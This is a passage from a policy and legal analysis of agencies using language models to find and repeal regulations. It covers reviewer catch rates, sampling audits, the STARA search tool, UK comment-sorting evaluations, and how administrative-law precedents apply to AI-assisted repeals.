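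Ascher's argument in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* can serve as a reply to Green. Senior officials have always delegated work to fallible subordinates and managed the risk with good instructions and attentive supervision. An agency wouldn't ban junior lawyers because they sometimes misread statutes. The Los Angeles audit strengthens this reply by showing how many errors people let through without AI. A fair test compares human-reviewed model output with the agency's existing process.

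The comparison with junior lawyers fails at scale. A junior might analyse a few sections a day, which a supervisor can keep up with, while SweetREX assessed more than a hundred each working day. After some months, a supervisor also knows which kinds of a junior's work to double-check. Juniors will often say when they are unsure, but a model may sound just as confident when it is guessing. Ascher accepts much of this. He notes that models lack professional accountability and that staff may "merely rubber-stamp" the output, and he thinks plans to automate most of a rulemaking task deserve extreme scepticism.

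Green and Ascher disagree mainly about whether good management can make supervision reliable enough. The debt-collection trial suggests that it can when the question is narrow and the evidence is on the screen. No published trial has tested how well reviewers judge whether a statute requires a regulation.

### Use a model only where checking is cheaper than redoing

Ascher's rule about verification matters most when an agency is in a hurry. If checking an answer takes as much effort as working it out, the agency can save time only by checking less.

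A YES in HUD's "statutorily required" column is much easier to check than a NO. Suppose the tool returns YES for raft inspections and quotes the clause under which the agency "shall" set inspection standards. A lawyer can look up the clause, read the definitions and exceptions around it, and confirm the answer in perhaps ten minutes. If the tool returns NO for the monthly drill, there is no clause to look up, and the lawyer has to repeat the whole search. By Ascher's rule, an agency could use the tool to find regulations it must keep, but couldn't rely on it to clear regulations for repeal. Yet in HUD's workflow, a NO put the section on the delete list.

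Both field settings support the rule. In the debt-collection trial, the assistant saved the most time on requirements where unaided students had to search many pages for a fact that it could quote. In Pakistan, the specific training moved judges towards improving text and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more work to verify. The format of the help also matters. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024, *Building a Better Lawyer*), in which highlighting passages in a legal complaint cut the time by 30% without a measured loss of quality. Summaries alone saved no time and brought no improvement.

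Ascher adds that an agency should generate no more than people have the capacity to review. Suppose a lawyer needs 40 hours to check a draft rule and Gemini needs 20 minutes to write one. One employee could then produce 120 drafts in the time the lawyer takes to check one. The agency can still issue only as many sound rules as its lawyers can check, and any extra drafts wait or go out unchecked.

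### Reviewing 46,000 sections

The invented tool in the earlier example, with a 5% error rate, marked 46,000 sections "not required", but statutes did require 8,000 of them. If a lawyer spends one hour on each marked section and works 1,760 hours a year, reviewing them all takes about 26 person-years. An hour is probably too little time to search every relevant statute. At the four minutes that Los Angeles court attorneys have for each case, the review would take only 1.7 person-years, so cursory review can be tempting.

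The number of errors that remain depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers notice and correct. This table assumes that they never remove a section that really was optional:

| Catch rate | Errors left | Share of the remaining list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 10% |
| 70% | 2,400 | 6% |
| 90% | 800 | 2% |
| 95% | 400 | 1% |

A catch rate of 70% is close to what unaided students achieved in the debt-collection trial. With a checklist and ten minutes, they rejected 8 of 11 cases with the most serious defects, or 73%. Those with the assistant rejected 9. Even a 70% catch rate would leave on the list 2,400 regulations that the agency has no authority simply to delete.

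A second reviewer with the same catch rate would reduce the 2,400 missed errors to 720 if the two reviewers made independent mistakes. This would take up to another 26 person-years. But their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. If an obscure appropriations act makes a rule mandatory, both lawyers are likely to miss it.

If time runs out, the default for unreviewed sections has a large effect on the number of wrongful repeals. Suppose the reviewers finish only 30,000 of the 46,000 sections, and the errors are evenly spread. They leave about 1,600 errors in the sections they reviewed, and the other 16,000 sections contain about 2,800 more. The agency wrongly repeals about 4,300 sections if it deletes unreviewed ones by default, but only about 1,600 if it keeps them in force until someone has checked them. Keeping them leaves some 13,000 optional rules on the books for longer, but the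 agency can still repeal those later.

### Designs that make review work better

An agency can ask reviewers to record their own answer before they see the model's. The experiment by Agudo and colleagues suggests that this protects the first judgment but not the final one, because people shift towards the AI's answer once they see it. The agency should therefore save the first answer and send any disagreement with the model to another lawyer. Answering first takes as long as doing the analysis without a model, so it makes most sense for high-stakes sections and a random share of the rest. It can also make the first answer less accurate when the model is right. In the experiment's two cases where the AI was correct, 63.2% of participants who saw its answer first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone.

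A supervisor can measure whether reviewers are paying attention by inserting some recommendations that are known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers correct. If they catch 35 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. An invented statute is too easy to spot, so a better choice would be an explanation that describes a duty in a real statute as a power. Someone also has to remove the planted errors afterwards, or the test could lead to an unlawful repeal.

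A random audit estimates how many errors remain after review. Experienced lawyers take a random sample from the final list and analyse each section from scratch, without seeing the model's reasoning. If 1% of the list were wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* sections contained no errors would be 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. So an agency that finds no errors in about 300 randomly chosen sections can claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. If it finds one error, it would have needed a sample of about 470 with no other errors to make the same claim. It can't keep sampling until it gets 300 clean sections in a row.

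If the auditors notice only 70% of errors, finding none in 300 sections supports a claim that the error rate is below about 1.4%, not 1%. But the agency can give them time to be thorough, since ten hours on each of 300 sections comes to 3,000 hours, about the same as four minutes on each of the 46,000. The audit doesn't correct the sections outside the sample, and an error rate just under 1% could still mean around 400 wrongful repeals. The agency can, however, use the result to decide whether to stop reviewing or go back to the list.

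A much smaller audit can show that a list isn't ready. If 17% of the recommendations are wrong, as they were before review in the example, a random sample of 20 has about a 98% chance of including at least one error. DOGE could have run this check on HUD's spreadsheets in a few days.

Published error rates would also help lawyers who use these tools elsewhere. After more than 1,500 cases involving AI hallucinations, courts have told lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) analysed the New York courts' rules and guidance and found that they call for evidence that doesn't exist, such as error rates and lists of tasks to avoid. Legal aid programmes are expected to track their own error rates despite having little money to spare, and a federal agency that plans to repeal thousands of regulations has far less excuse for not doing so.

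## What can these tools do well?

Language models can search a large body of law for one clearly described kind of provision, and they can sort thousands of public comments by topic. In the best-measured case, a search system found nearly every item on lists people had compiled by hand, and many that they had missed. San Francisco's lawyers used the same system to find reporting duties the city no longer needed, but people decided what to repeal.

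### What people miss on their own

Every year since 2007, the Federal Reserve has sent Congress a report on $1 coins. The government stopped making the coins for circulation in 2012, and the Fed has recommended ending the report ever since (Surani, Gailmard et al., *What Is the Law?*, 2025).

The US Code has about 33 million words, which would take a full-time reader more than a year to read once. In 1982, Justice Department lawyers began counting the federal crimes in it, and after two years they had only a rough estimate of 3,000.

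Specialists with a narrower task also miss things. Attorneys at the Department of Labor spend over six months compiling an annual comparison of the states' unemployment insurance laws. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, compared that compilation's yes-or-no answers with those of STARA, an AI search system. In 181 cases, STARA reported a provision that the attorneys had not listed. The researchers read the statutes and found that STARA was right in 135 of those cases. The published counts imply that the attorneys had found roughly 80% to 85% of the provisions.

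Many of the missing provisions let a state waive repayment of overpaid benefits, so an adviser who relied on the compilation could tell a worker to repay money that the state might have forgiven. The attorneys probably missed these provisions for some of the same reasons that models miss links between rules. States word the same idea differently, and the important phrase may be in a definition or a cross-reference.

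There is a strong case for using AI tools to search a whole legal code for obsolete provisions. Without them, often nobody would search at all, and an obsolete requirement wastes people's time every year it stays in force. Even a tool that found only two-thirds of the obsolete provisions would be useful, provided that somebody checked each one before repealing it.

### How STARA searches a whole code

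Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) built STARA, the Statutory Research Assistant, to find every provision of a given kind. It first splits a legal code into pieces of about 1,000 words, then attaches to each piece the text needed to understand it, such as headings, definitions, cross-references and the opening words of a list. For example, a ferry statute might say "The agency shall set inspection standards for", followed by a list whose third item is just "life rafts". That item contains no duty unless it is read with the opening words.

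A user then describes what to look for, such as any provision that requires an agency to report to Congress. A keyword filter usually narrows the code to several thousand candidates, though the user can skip it and search everything. A language model judges each candidate separately and gives a reason. Surani and colleagues used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta that is modest by current standards.

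STARA works through the whole code, so it can find a duty in a chapter that nobody cited. SweetREX read only the statutes that a regulation cited.

The developers tested STARA against three lists that people had already compiled:

| Search | Items on the old list | Share of those found | New items found | Correct in a sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 99.5% | 5,365 | 96% |
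| Sections creating federal crimes | 1,469 | 99.8% | 514 | 98% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 100% | 33 | 94% |

These results are impressive but slightly less certain than they look. If 48 results in a sample of 50 are correct, the true rate could plausibly be between about 86% and over 99%. The provisions on the old lists may also be the ones that are easier to find. The compilers of the crime list searched for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned", and STARA also filters by keyword, so both could miss a crime with unusual wording.

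Finding a provision is also easier than describing it. STARA fully and correctly described the banned conduct, its severity and the penalty for only 76% of sampled offences. The same model did so for 28% without the context and detailed instructions that RegLab added.

General-purpose research tools did far worse on the crime list. Google's Gemini Deep Research found 14% of the known crimes and OpenAI's equivalent found 4%. A survey tool from Westlaw, the legal database, found 7% and cited 121 provisions that do not exist. Newer versions may do better.

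The 1,647 unemployment insurance questions, spread across fifty states, were a harder test. STARA was 83% accurate when Afane and colleagues scored it against the Labor Department's answers, and 92% after they corrected those answers. Westlaw's tool scored 58% and LexisNexis's scored 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored about 50%. The researchers work at the lab that built STARA, and they fully rechecked only STARA's errors. Fully rechecking Westlaw's errors would probably have raised its score only slightly, because in a check of three questions, only 5 of its 47 apparent false alarms turned out to be correct. Westlaw also limits queries to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from their questions.

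STARA still misreads statutes. For example, a Michigan law allows the state to share information about food stamps, but STARA interpreted it as allowing the state to deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits. It also missed 69 provisions that the attorneys had listed, partly because its keyword filter had removed them. Stanford RegLab's *STARA Datasets* advises users to check critical information against the original statutes.

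Before repealing regulations, the ferry agency could use this kind of search to look for every statutory provision that orders it to issue a rule, have lawyers confirm each result, and match the confirmed duties to its regulations. An unmatched regulation might still be required by a court decision or by an appropriations act that never entered the Code. But a reviewer who saw a NO in the spreadsheet could check it against the list of duties. Surani and colleagues did not test a search for duties to issue rules, so the agency would have to measure its accuracy first.

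### What San Francisco did with the results

The San Francisco project began when one department asked the City Attorney's Office which of its own reporting rules were outdated or duplicated, according to Apolitical's *STARA how San Francisco used AI to clean up its municipal code*. The office, which was already working with RegLab, widened the search to the whole city government.

The AI tool STARA searched 16 million words of a city's municipal code and resolutions and found 528 required reports (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge*, 2025). The number had more than doubled since 2000, while the city's workforce had grown by about 10%. One provision still required the director of public works to report on newspaper racks every two years.

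The office then asked departments which reports were obsolete, duplicated or no longer useful. After this human review, City Attorney David Chiu introduced an ordinance in June 2025 to delete or consolidate 174 reports, or 36% of those the city could amend, and leave the rest unchanged (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney Introduces Legislation to Modernize Municipal Code with Technology*, 2025).

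The list identified provisions that required a report, whether or not the report was useful, and made no recommendations. At HUD, by contrast, the tool proposed deletions and staff had to object. San Francisco also had a legal advantage, because its proposal went to the city's legislators, who can repeal duties that they or their predecessors created, while a federal agency can't cancel a duty that Congress imposed.

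The cost savings are harder to measure. In the separate search for commissions, two city employees spent about two hours on part of the code and found 60% and 86% of the 35 known bodies there. STARA searched the entire code and the city's resolutions in 20 minutes, for 86 cents of computing. The developers estimated that a full human search would cost about $3,000, but they extrapolated from two people. The 86 cents also excludes the work of checking the results and consulting departments, which probably took far longer than the search. The strongest evidence of a benefit may be Chiu's remark that his office would likely never have undertaken the reporting project without STARA because the code is so long.

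### Ohio and Virginia

In 2020, Ohio began searching its administrative code for redundant or outdated rules using RegExplorer, a tool made by Deloitte, the firm that later had to refund part of its fee in Australia. This was two years before ChatGPT, so the early work probably did not use a language model like today's. Staff were to review the output and decide which rules qualified (WOSU, 2020). According to Axios' *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* (2024), the state's team asked the tool for outdated and duplicative sections and found thousands of pages on lottery games that nobody had played in decades. This is a good use of such a tool because staff can call the lottery commission to confirm that a game no longer exists.

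In January 2023, Ohio Lieutenant Governor Jon Husted announced a plan to cut 5 million words, according to WYSU (2023). He told Pluribus News that RegExplorer had enabled the state to remove 2.2 million words and rescind nearly 900 rules. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ohio Is Using AI to Cut Red Tape DOGE Should Too* gives nearly the same numbers for words and rules that the state had "identified" as unnecessary, so it is unclear how much text Ohio had actually repealed.

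Ohio agencies would have had to find rules to remove even without AI. Loyola University Chicago's *Regulatory Reduction Efforts in Ohio* explains that a state law required them to remove at least 30% of their regulatory restrictions over three years. The totals come from Ohio officials and supporters of the programme, and they don't include how often RegExplorer flagged a rule that the state still needed. Another state would most want to know this before copying the programme.

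Virginia's programme is newer. The Virginia Office of the Governor's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025) announced an order launching a pilot with "agentic" AI, software that can carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one. The pilot uses the software to look for redundancies and wording that agencies could improve. According to Government Technology, the order also requires agencies to use AI in the reviews they hold every four years, starting with reviews after 31 December 2025, and gives people a role in those reviews.

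Virginia had already streamlined 26.8% of its regulatory requirements when the governor signed the order, so that reduction was not a result of the AI pilot. The state said it would save more than $1.2 billion a year (Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to ‘supercharge’ streamlining regulatory requirements* (2025)). To judge the pilot, an outsider would need to know how many of the AI's suggestions agencies accepted, how many they rejected, and how many of the accepted ones later proved wrong.

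### Sorting public comments

The UK government has tested comment analysis more openly. Its Incubator for AI built Consult, a tool that groups responses to a public consultation into themes. Policy staff edit and approve the themes, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more of them. Staff can see how often each theme appears and open the original responses.

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports the largest of these tests, in which 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. It measured agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing themes and wrong ones. For example, if a reviewer assigns themes A and C to a response and Consult assigns only A, the score for that response is 0.67. Consult averaged 0.816 against a single reviewer, while pairs of reviewers averaged 0.710 against each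 other. Consult did about equally well on responses from people with and without a disability.

The test was large, but its design favoured Consult because reviewers saw Consult's answer first and changed it if they disagreed. If two reviewers start from the same answer and each makes a few different changes, both will end up closer to that answer than to each other, even if the answer was mediocre. Automation bias would favour Consult further. A fairer test would have people sort the responses without seeing the tool's answer. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* (December 2025) included this kind of blind comparison for a similar tool, built with the Alan Turing Institute, and concluded that the tool was accurate.

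The scores can also vary widely between rounds of review. On responses from an organized campaign, Consult scored about 0.42 and 0.46 against two sets of reviewers, who scored only 0.48 against each other. In a second round with single reviewers, Consult's score rose to 0.86.

Consult saves a lot of time. It sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the output (Horton, *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025)). The checking took less than two seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. In the disability benefits test, reviewers took a median of 19 seconds for each response. The government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult on the water review,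 and the Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports 0.76 on an earlier Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures.

### How a decisive comment can get lost

The UK tests mainly measure whether officials would correctly understand what most people said. When the evaluators checked whether errors changed the ranking of themes, they left out any theme found in fewer than 5% of responses. That makes sense for a consultation meant to gauge opinion. In US notice and comment, however, one letter can matter more than ten thousand others if it identifies a legal problem that the agency has to answer. If the ferry agency received 50,000 comments, a theme would have to appear in 2,500 of them to reach the 5% threshold, but the captains' association would send only one.

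Two other results from the disability benefits test suggest that Consult could lose such a letter. Reviewers added themes nearly three times as often as they removed them, so the tool's usual mistake was to omit a theme. They also marked 4.5% of responses "none of the above", which meant the response made a substantive point that no theme covered. In the main round of 70,738 responses, that is about 3,200. The Incubator for AI takes this low rate as reassurance that the list of themes was complete enough. That is reasonable for common themes, but a new legal objection could easily be among the 3,200, and Consult itself could not apply the "none of the above" label.

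The comment tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could fail in a different way, by correctly labeling the letter "oppose" but leaving out the reason, which the agency has to answer.

Agencies can reduce this risk by having staff read every comment that fits no theme or cites a legal provision. They can also measure it by testing the tool on old comment files, as Ascher recommends, and counting how many it picks out of the comments they answered in past preambles.

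### What the successes share, and what nobody has measured

STARA and Consult do best on narrow questions. A lawyer can confirm whether a provision requires a report by reading one passage, whereas HUD's tool had to judge both what the law requires and whether a regulation was worth its cost. Narrowing the scope can also help. LexisNexis's tool was 83% accurate when Afane and colleagues asked it 24 questions about three states at a time, and 66% accurate when it surveyed all the states at once.

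People could also check both tools' output against its source, because STARA cites the provision and Consult displays the response. These checks are much better at catching errors in what a tool finds than at revealing what it misses. RegLab could estimate how much STARA missed only because other people had already spent years compiling lists by hand. An agency that wants to know how often a tool overlooks a statutory duty would need a similar reference set, which lawyers would have to spend time building before the tool could save them any work.

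Often there is no way to tell whether a tool does better or worse than the staff it assists, because nobody has measured how often the staff make mistakes. The figures from Ohio and Virginia include no human error rate. The most important question in a repeal is whether a statute requires the rule, and no published figure shows how often government lawyers get the answer wrong under ordinary deadlines. So neither DOGE nor critics of SweetREX can show whether the tool was more or less accurate than a rushed lawyer.

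An agency could compare lawyers' accuracy with and without the tool by giving the same 200 sections to one group working as usual and another using the tool. A separate panel would then determine the correct answers from the statutes, without knowing which group had given which answer. The panel shouldn't assume that the agency's existing answers are correct. In the test of STARA, making that assumption about the Labor Department's compilation would have meant counting 135 correct findings as errors.

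## What must an agency show for an AI-assisted repeal to survive in court?

An agency must show the same things for an AI-assisted repeal as for any other. It needs statutory authority, adequate published reasons, answers to the significant comments (or a valid reason for not taking comments), and a decision by the official Congress empowered to make it. Models make errors that can lead a court to strike down a repeal on any of these grounds. Lawyers disagree about whether a repeal with sound published reasons is unlawful if nobody at the agency considered those reasons.

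Suppose the ferry agency repeals the monthly raft drill. Its tool marked the drill rule "not required", and Gemini wrote a preamble in 20 minutes with two reasons for the repeal: the statute doesn't authorize the drill, and the drill costs operators $4 million a year with little benefit to safety. An official spent 12 minutes on the draft. According to Ascher and Lewis, DOGE proposed that amount of time for human review of an AI-generated deregulatory proposal. The administrator signed the final rule. The captains' association sues because its members can't get a licence without completing the drill.

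### Authority in the statute

Under *Loper Bright*, the judge owes no deference to the agency's reading of the statute, whether a lawyer or a model produced it. She would probably find that the statute lets the agency decide whether to require the drill. The agency can therefore repeal the requirement, but its first reason for doing so is wrong.

A court can reject a repeal because the agency gave a wrong legal reason, even if the agency had the power to act. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that judges may uphold a decision only on the grounds the agency gave for it, and that a decision based on a mistaken view of the law can't stand. If the ferry agency had relied only on a mistaken claim that it lacked authority, the judge would have to reject the repeal, even though the agency could have ended the drill for policy reasons. A model that drafts a preamble from a NO in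 a spreadsheet like HUD's can easily make this mistake by writing "not authorized" when it should write "not required".

The ferry agency has a second reason, the cost of the drill, so the repeal may survive if that reason is sound and the judge is convinced the agency would have repealed the rule for that reason alone. A second reason couldn't have saved a repeal of the raft inspection rule, because the statute requires that rule.

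Judges may still give some weight to an agency's reading of a statute. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), which *Loper Bright* left in place, how much weight depends on the care behind the reading, the quality of its reasoning and its consistency with what the agency said before. A reading that reverses ten years of the agency's practice after 12 minutes of review would probably get very little weight.

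### Reasons for the change

The leading case on the reasons an agency must give, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a repeal. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration dropped a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court held that the repeal was arbitrary, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court listed typical faults, including that an agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem" or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Ascher and Lewis observe that common model errors resemble these faults. An omitted finding is a failure to consider something important, and a misdescribed study produces an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

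The obvious alternative to a monthly raft drill is a quarterly one, but HUD's tool had no option for replacing "monthly" with "quarterly". An agency that relied on such a tool would have no record that anyone had considered the alternative. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, suggest that an agency has a stronger legal position if the model sets out three possible standards with their advantages and disadvantages and officials choose one. If the model proposes one standard and the agency adopts it without further explanation, the agency may have failed its duty to consider alternatives, as it would have if staff had done the same without AI.

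Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency ending the drill normally has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but doesn't have to prove that ending the drill is better than keeping it. It needs a more detailed justification if it contradicts its own earlier findings or upsets serious reliance on the old policy. Gemini's draft asserts that drills have "little benefit" and omits the agency's finding that they save lives, which is probably the draft's worst flaw.

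*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) shows that a repeal can fail in court when the agency relies on a legal conclusion alone. The department had ended DACA, a programme that protected people brought to the United States as children from deportation, after the Attorney General concluded that it was unlawful. Everyone agreed that the department could end the programme. The dispute was about "the procedure the agency followed in doing so", as Chief Justice Roberts wrote (quoted in Fishman, 2023, *(Chief Justice) Roberts' Rules of Reliance*). The Court set the decision aside because the department had not considered how people relied on the programme, or whether it could keep the protection from deportation while ending benefits such as work permits. An agency that relied on an AI tool's finding that a rule was unlawful would still have to consider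 those questions.

The Court in *Regents* also refused to consider a fuller explanation that a new Secretary wrote nine months later. An agency's lawyers therefore can't supply reasons missing from a 20-minute draft once someone has sued. The agency would have to make a new decision, with its own procedure and reasons.

A repeal can survive an invented citation, because the APA requires courts to consider whether an error was prejudicial. If Gemini invented a source for a remark about the history of ferries, the judge would probably treat the mistake as harmless, though she might read the rest of the preamble with more suspicion. But if the $4 million estimate came from a study that doesn't exist, the agency would lose its only remaining reason for the repeal.

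Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency also has to justify its use of the AI model. When agencies base rules on mathematical models, courts require them to explain the assumptions and give a "full analytical defense" of any part someone challenges. On this argument, the ferry agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted Gemini, how it validated the output, and why it considers the results reliable. The comparison with mathematical models is convincing when the AI's output is used as evidence, such as a count of commenters who reported injuries during drills. It is weaker when the AI only drafted prose, because a judge can check a cost estimate against the study behind it without knowing whether AI wrote the sentence.

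### Answers to significant comments

The captains' association had raised the licensing problem in a comment letter, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* that agencies must answer significant comments. If the software filed the letter under "oppose" and nobody answered the point about licences, the association has a strong claim. It can compare its letter with the final rule to show that there is no reply, without having to prove that AI was involved.

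Agencies relied on summaries long before language models. Jones and Ünel note that agencies often hire contractors to read and summarize comments, and that AI mainly changes the scale and speed of this work. But the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, has warned that "dependence on severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. Ascher and Lewis think an agency could break this rule by letting a model answer the comments and approving the result unread, though they concede that the rule's limits are far from clear. A challenger would also have trouble proving that a summary was skewed, because agencies usually keep internal summaries out of the record they give the court.

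The comment period may also limit what challengers can argue in court, because courts often refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised with the agency during the rulemaking. If a model's draft contains a subtle mistake about raft design and no engineer notices it within the 30 days for comment, a challenger who finds it later may not be allowed to raise it.

### Good cause for skipping comments

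The ferry agency might try to avoid public comment altogether. In an April 2025 memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, the President told agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without notice and comment wherever the APA's good-cause exception allowed it. He argued that the exception would apply because keeping an unlawful regulation in force is contrary to the public interest. He also argued that comments are "unnecessary" when an agency must repeal a rule to comply with a Supreme Court ruling.

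An agency can't skip public comment on public-interest grounds merely because leaving the old rule in place for a few more months would do harm. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit rejected an emergency rule that let a manufacturer pay penalties and go on selling engines that missed an emissions standard. The court explained that taking comments must itself harm the public interest, for instance because an early announcement would let people evade the rule. It also confined "unnecessary" to routine changes that matter little to industry or the public, and few repeals that someone cares enough to challenge will fit that description.

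The argument about Supreme Court rulings is stronger, but only for some of the ten decisions in the memorandum. *Sackett v. EPA* (2023) narrowed the range of waters covered by the Clean Water Act, and a few months later the Biden administration amended its definition without taking comments, arguing that the ruling left it no choice. *Loper Bright* is also on the list, but it did not declare any housing or transport rule unlawful, so an agency that cites it to repeal such a rule is relying on its own contestable reading of a statute.

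A model's NO is no evidence that a rule is unlawful on its face. The raft drill is lawful, so the exception wouldn't cover its repeal. In a closer case, the agency would be using its own legal conclusion to avoid the procedure in which outsiders could show that the conclusion was wrong. Fast drafting further weakens the case for skipping that procedure, because an agency that can produce a proposal in 20 minutes has more time to ask the public about it.

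The memorandum also made it easier to repeal a rule than to keep one. Each repeal had to include a brief statement of why good cause applied, while each suspect regulation that the agency decided to keep required a one-page explanation to OIRA. If an agency also used a spreadsheet like HUD's, where deletion was the default, its employees would have to argue twice for keeping a rule, and the agency could repeal it without hearing from anyone outside the agency.

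### The official who has to decide

Suppose Congress gave the power over crew training to the ferry agency's administrator. The main cases on what such an official must do personally concern a Secretary of Agriculture who capped the fees that traders at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. In the first *Morgan* decision (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could sift and analyse the evidence, but the official had to consider it himself before deciding. When the case returned in 1941, the Court held that the traders' lawyers should not have been allowed to question the Secretary about how much of the record he had read and whom he had consulted.

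These decisions require the administrator to consider the case for repeal, but outsiders can rarely enforce that duty because a court normally won't ask whether she did. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) does allow such questions after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, and some agencies' records reveal more than their officials intended.

Letting an outsider make the decision is a more serious fault than delegating it to staff. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit struck down an FCC arrangement that let state commissions decide when phone companies must open parts of their networks to competitors. Agencies may ask outsiders for advice, but they may not "rubber-stamp" others' decisions. Google built Gemini, so a challenger could argue that the ferry agency had let an outsider decide.

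That argument will probably fail where the agency's own staff wrote the prompt and ran the software. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that a federal court in the humanities grants case held that ChatGPT's classifications were "the Government's own". This stops officials from blaming the chatbot, but it also makes it harder for challengers to claim that officials gave their power away to the chatbot. A challenger would have a better claim if people from another body had chosen the rules and run the tool, and the administrator had merely signed.

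A court can disqualify an official who has an "unalterably closed mind" on a critical question, although Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which anyone has met that standard. They suggest that AI might change this, since a model with the wrong prompt may be incapable of treating an adverse comment as having merit. But if the model is only a tool, the administrator's mind is what counts, and she can still overrule the model.

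### A hasty decision without a chatbot

A recent ruling on education grants helps to distinguish the problems caused by haste from those caused by AI, because nothing in the National Law Review's account of the case suggests that anyone used AI. On 5 February 2025 the acting Secretary of Education, Denise Carter, ordered staff to review all grants and end those that conflicted with the administration's priorities, including any that supported diversity, equity and inclusion. Seven employees did the reviews in about a week, according to the National Law Review. Within two weeks the department had ended 104 of 109 grants in two teacher-training programmes, worth more than $600 million. Eight states sued, and they say in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (State of California, 2026) that the department sent identical termination letters.

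On 17 September 2026 Judge Angel Kelley vacated the directive. She found it arbitrary because the department had not defined DEI, acknowledged that it was reversing its own published priorities, considered the people who relied on the grants, or considered giving recipients notice and a chance to fix any problem. A lawyer could raise the same objections to a careless AI-drafted repeal. Kelley also called the order hasty, according to the Associated Press' *Judge strikes down Trump policy that cut millions in teacher-training money*, and described reliance on the grants as "many, substantial, and deep-rooted".

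The reviewers may not have worked especially fast. If they looked only at those 109 grants, and one person read each, they had about 16 apiece, or roughly three each working day, a far slower pace than SweetREX's. (They may have had many others to read, since the directive covered every grant in the department.)

More time could have fixed some of the defects. With six months, staff could have asked universities whom they had hired on the strength of five-year grants, and offered recipients a chance to change their programmes. But Kelley also found the directive contrary to law, which more time would not have fixed. The statutes behind the grants required recipients to recruit diverse educators and serve underserved communities. The department had therefore penalized applicants for "the very criteria Congress expressly require the agency to promote", according to the ruling, as quoted in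 Education Week's *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (2026). A careful lawyer following the directive, or an accurate model prompted with it, would have ended the same grants unlawfully.

Haste and a bad instruction were therefore enough to lose the case. A language model adds its own errors, such as invented sources and misread definitions, but it could also have made the directive look much better. A current model asked to satisfy *Fox* and *Regents* could have written a preamble within minutes that defined DEI, acknowledged the change, and discussed reliance and alternatives. The department would still have lost on the statutes. Without the statutory problem, the judge would have had to decide whether a paragraph on reliance was enough when nobody had considered the issue.

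### Do reasons count if nobody weighed them?

On one view, whether the repeal survives depends on the agency's published reasons. Jones and Ünel point out that nothing in the APA bars agencies from using computational tools, even to recommend policy. They think a court is unlikely to examine how the agency used AI if the rule is supported by evidence, answers the significant comments and is coherently explained, unless something outside the rule makes the judge suspect that the agency relied on AI too much. A rule with gaps in its evidence, responses or explanation fails whether or not a model wrote it.

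Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches a similar position by asking whether the tool works. He argued in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021) that responsible automation might serve the aims of administrative law better than current practice does. In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, he now adds that an agency may use a properly validated tool even to help make policy, and that deliberately refusing a tool proven better than people would almost certainly be arbitrary.

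Coglianese's condition is hard to meet for the decisions that matter most in a repeal. He got ChatGPT to recommend lowering the national ozone limit from 70 parts per billion to 60, and it gave confident reasons. He concludes that the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't lawfully rely on that answer alone. The agency sets basically one national standard per pollutant, so nobody can check how often such recommendations are right. Officials would need to study the health evidence and compare the effects of different limits, much as they do now.

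Under his argument, the ferry agency can ask the model thousands of times whether a statute requires a given section, and lawyers can score a sample of the answers. But the agency has to do its own analysis of whether ferries should hold a monthly drill, which is a single decision about safety and cost.

Coglianese cites DOGE's contract review at the Department of Veterans Affairs as an example of what to avoid. DOGE asked a language model which health-care contracts were not "directly supporting patient care", and the model reportedly picked out contracts for critical safety equipment. The man who wrote the code later said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

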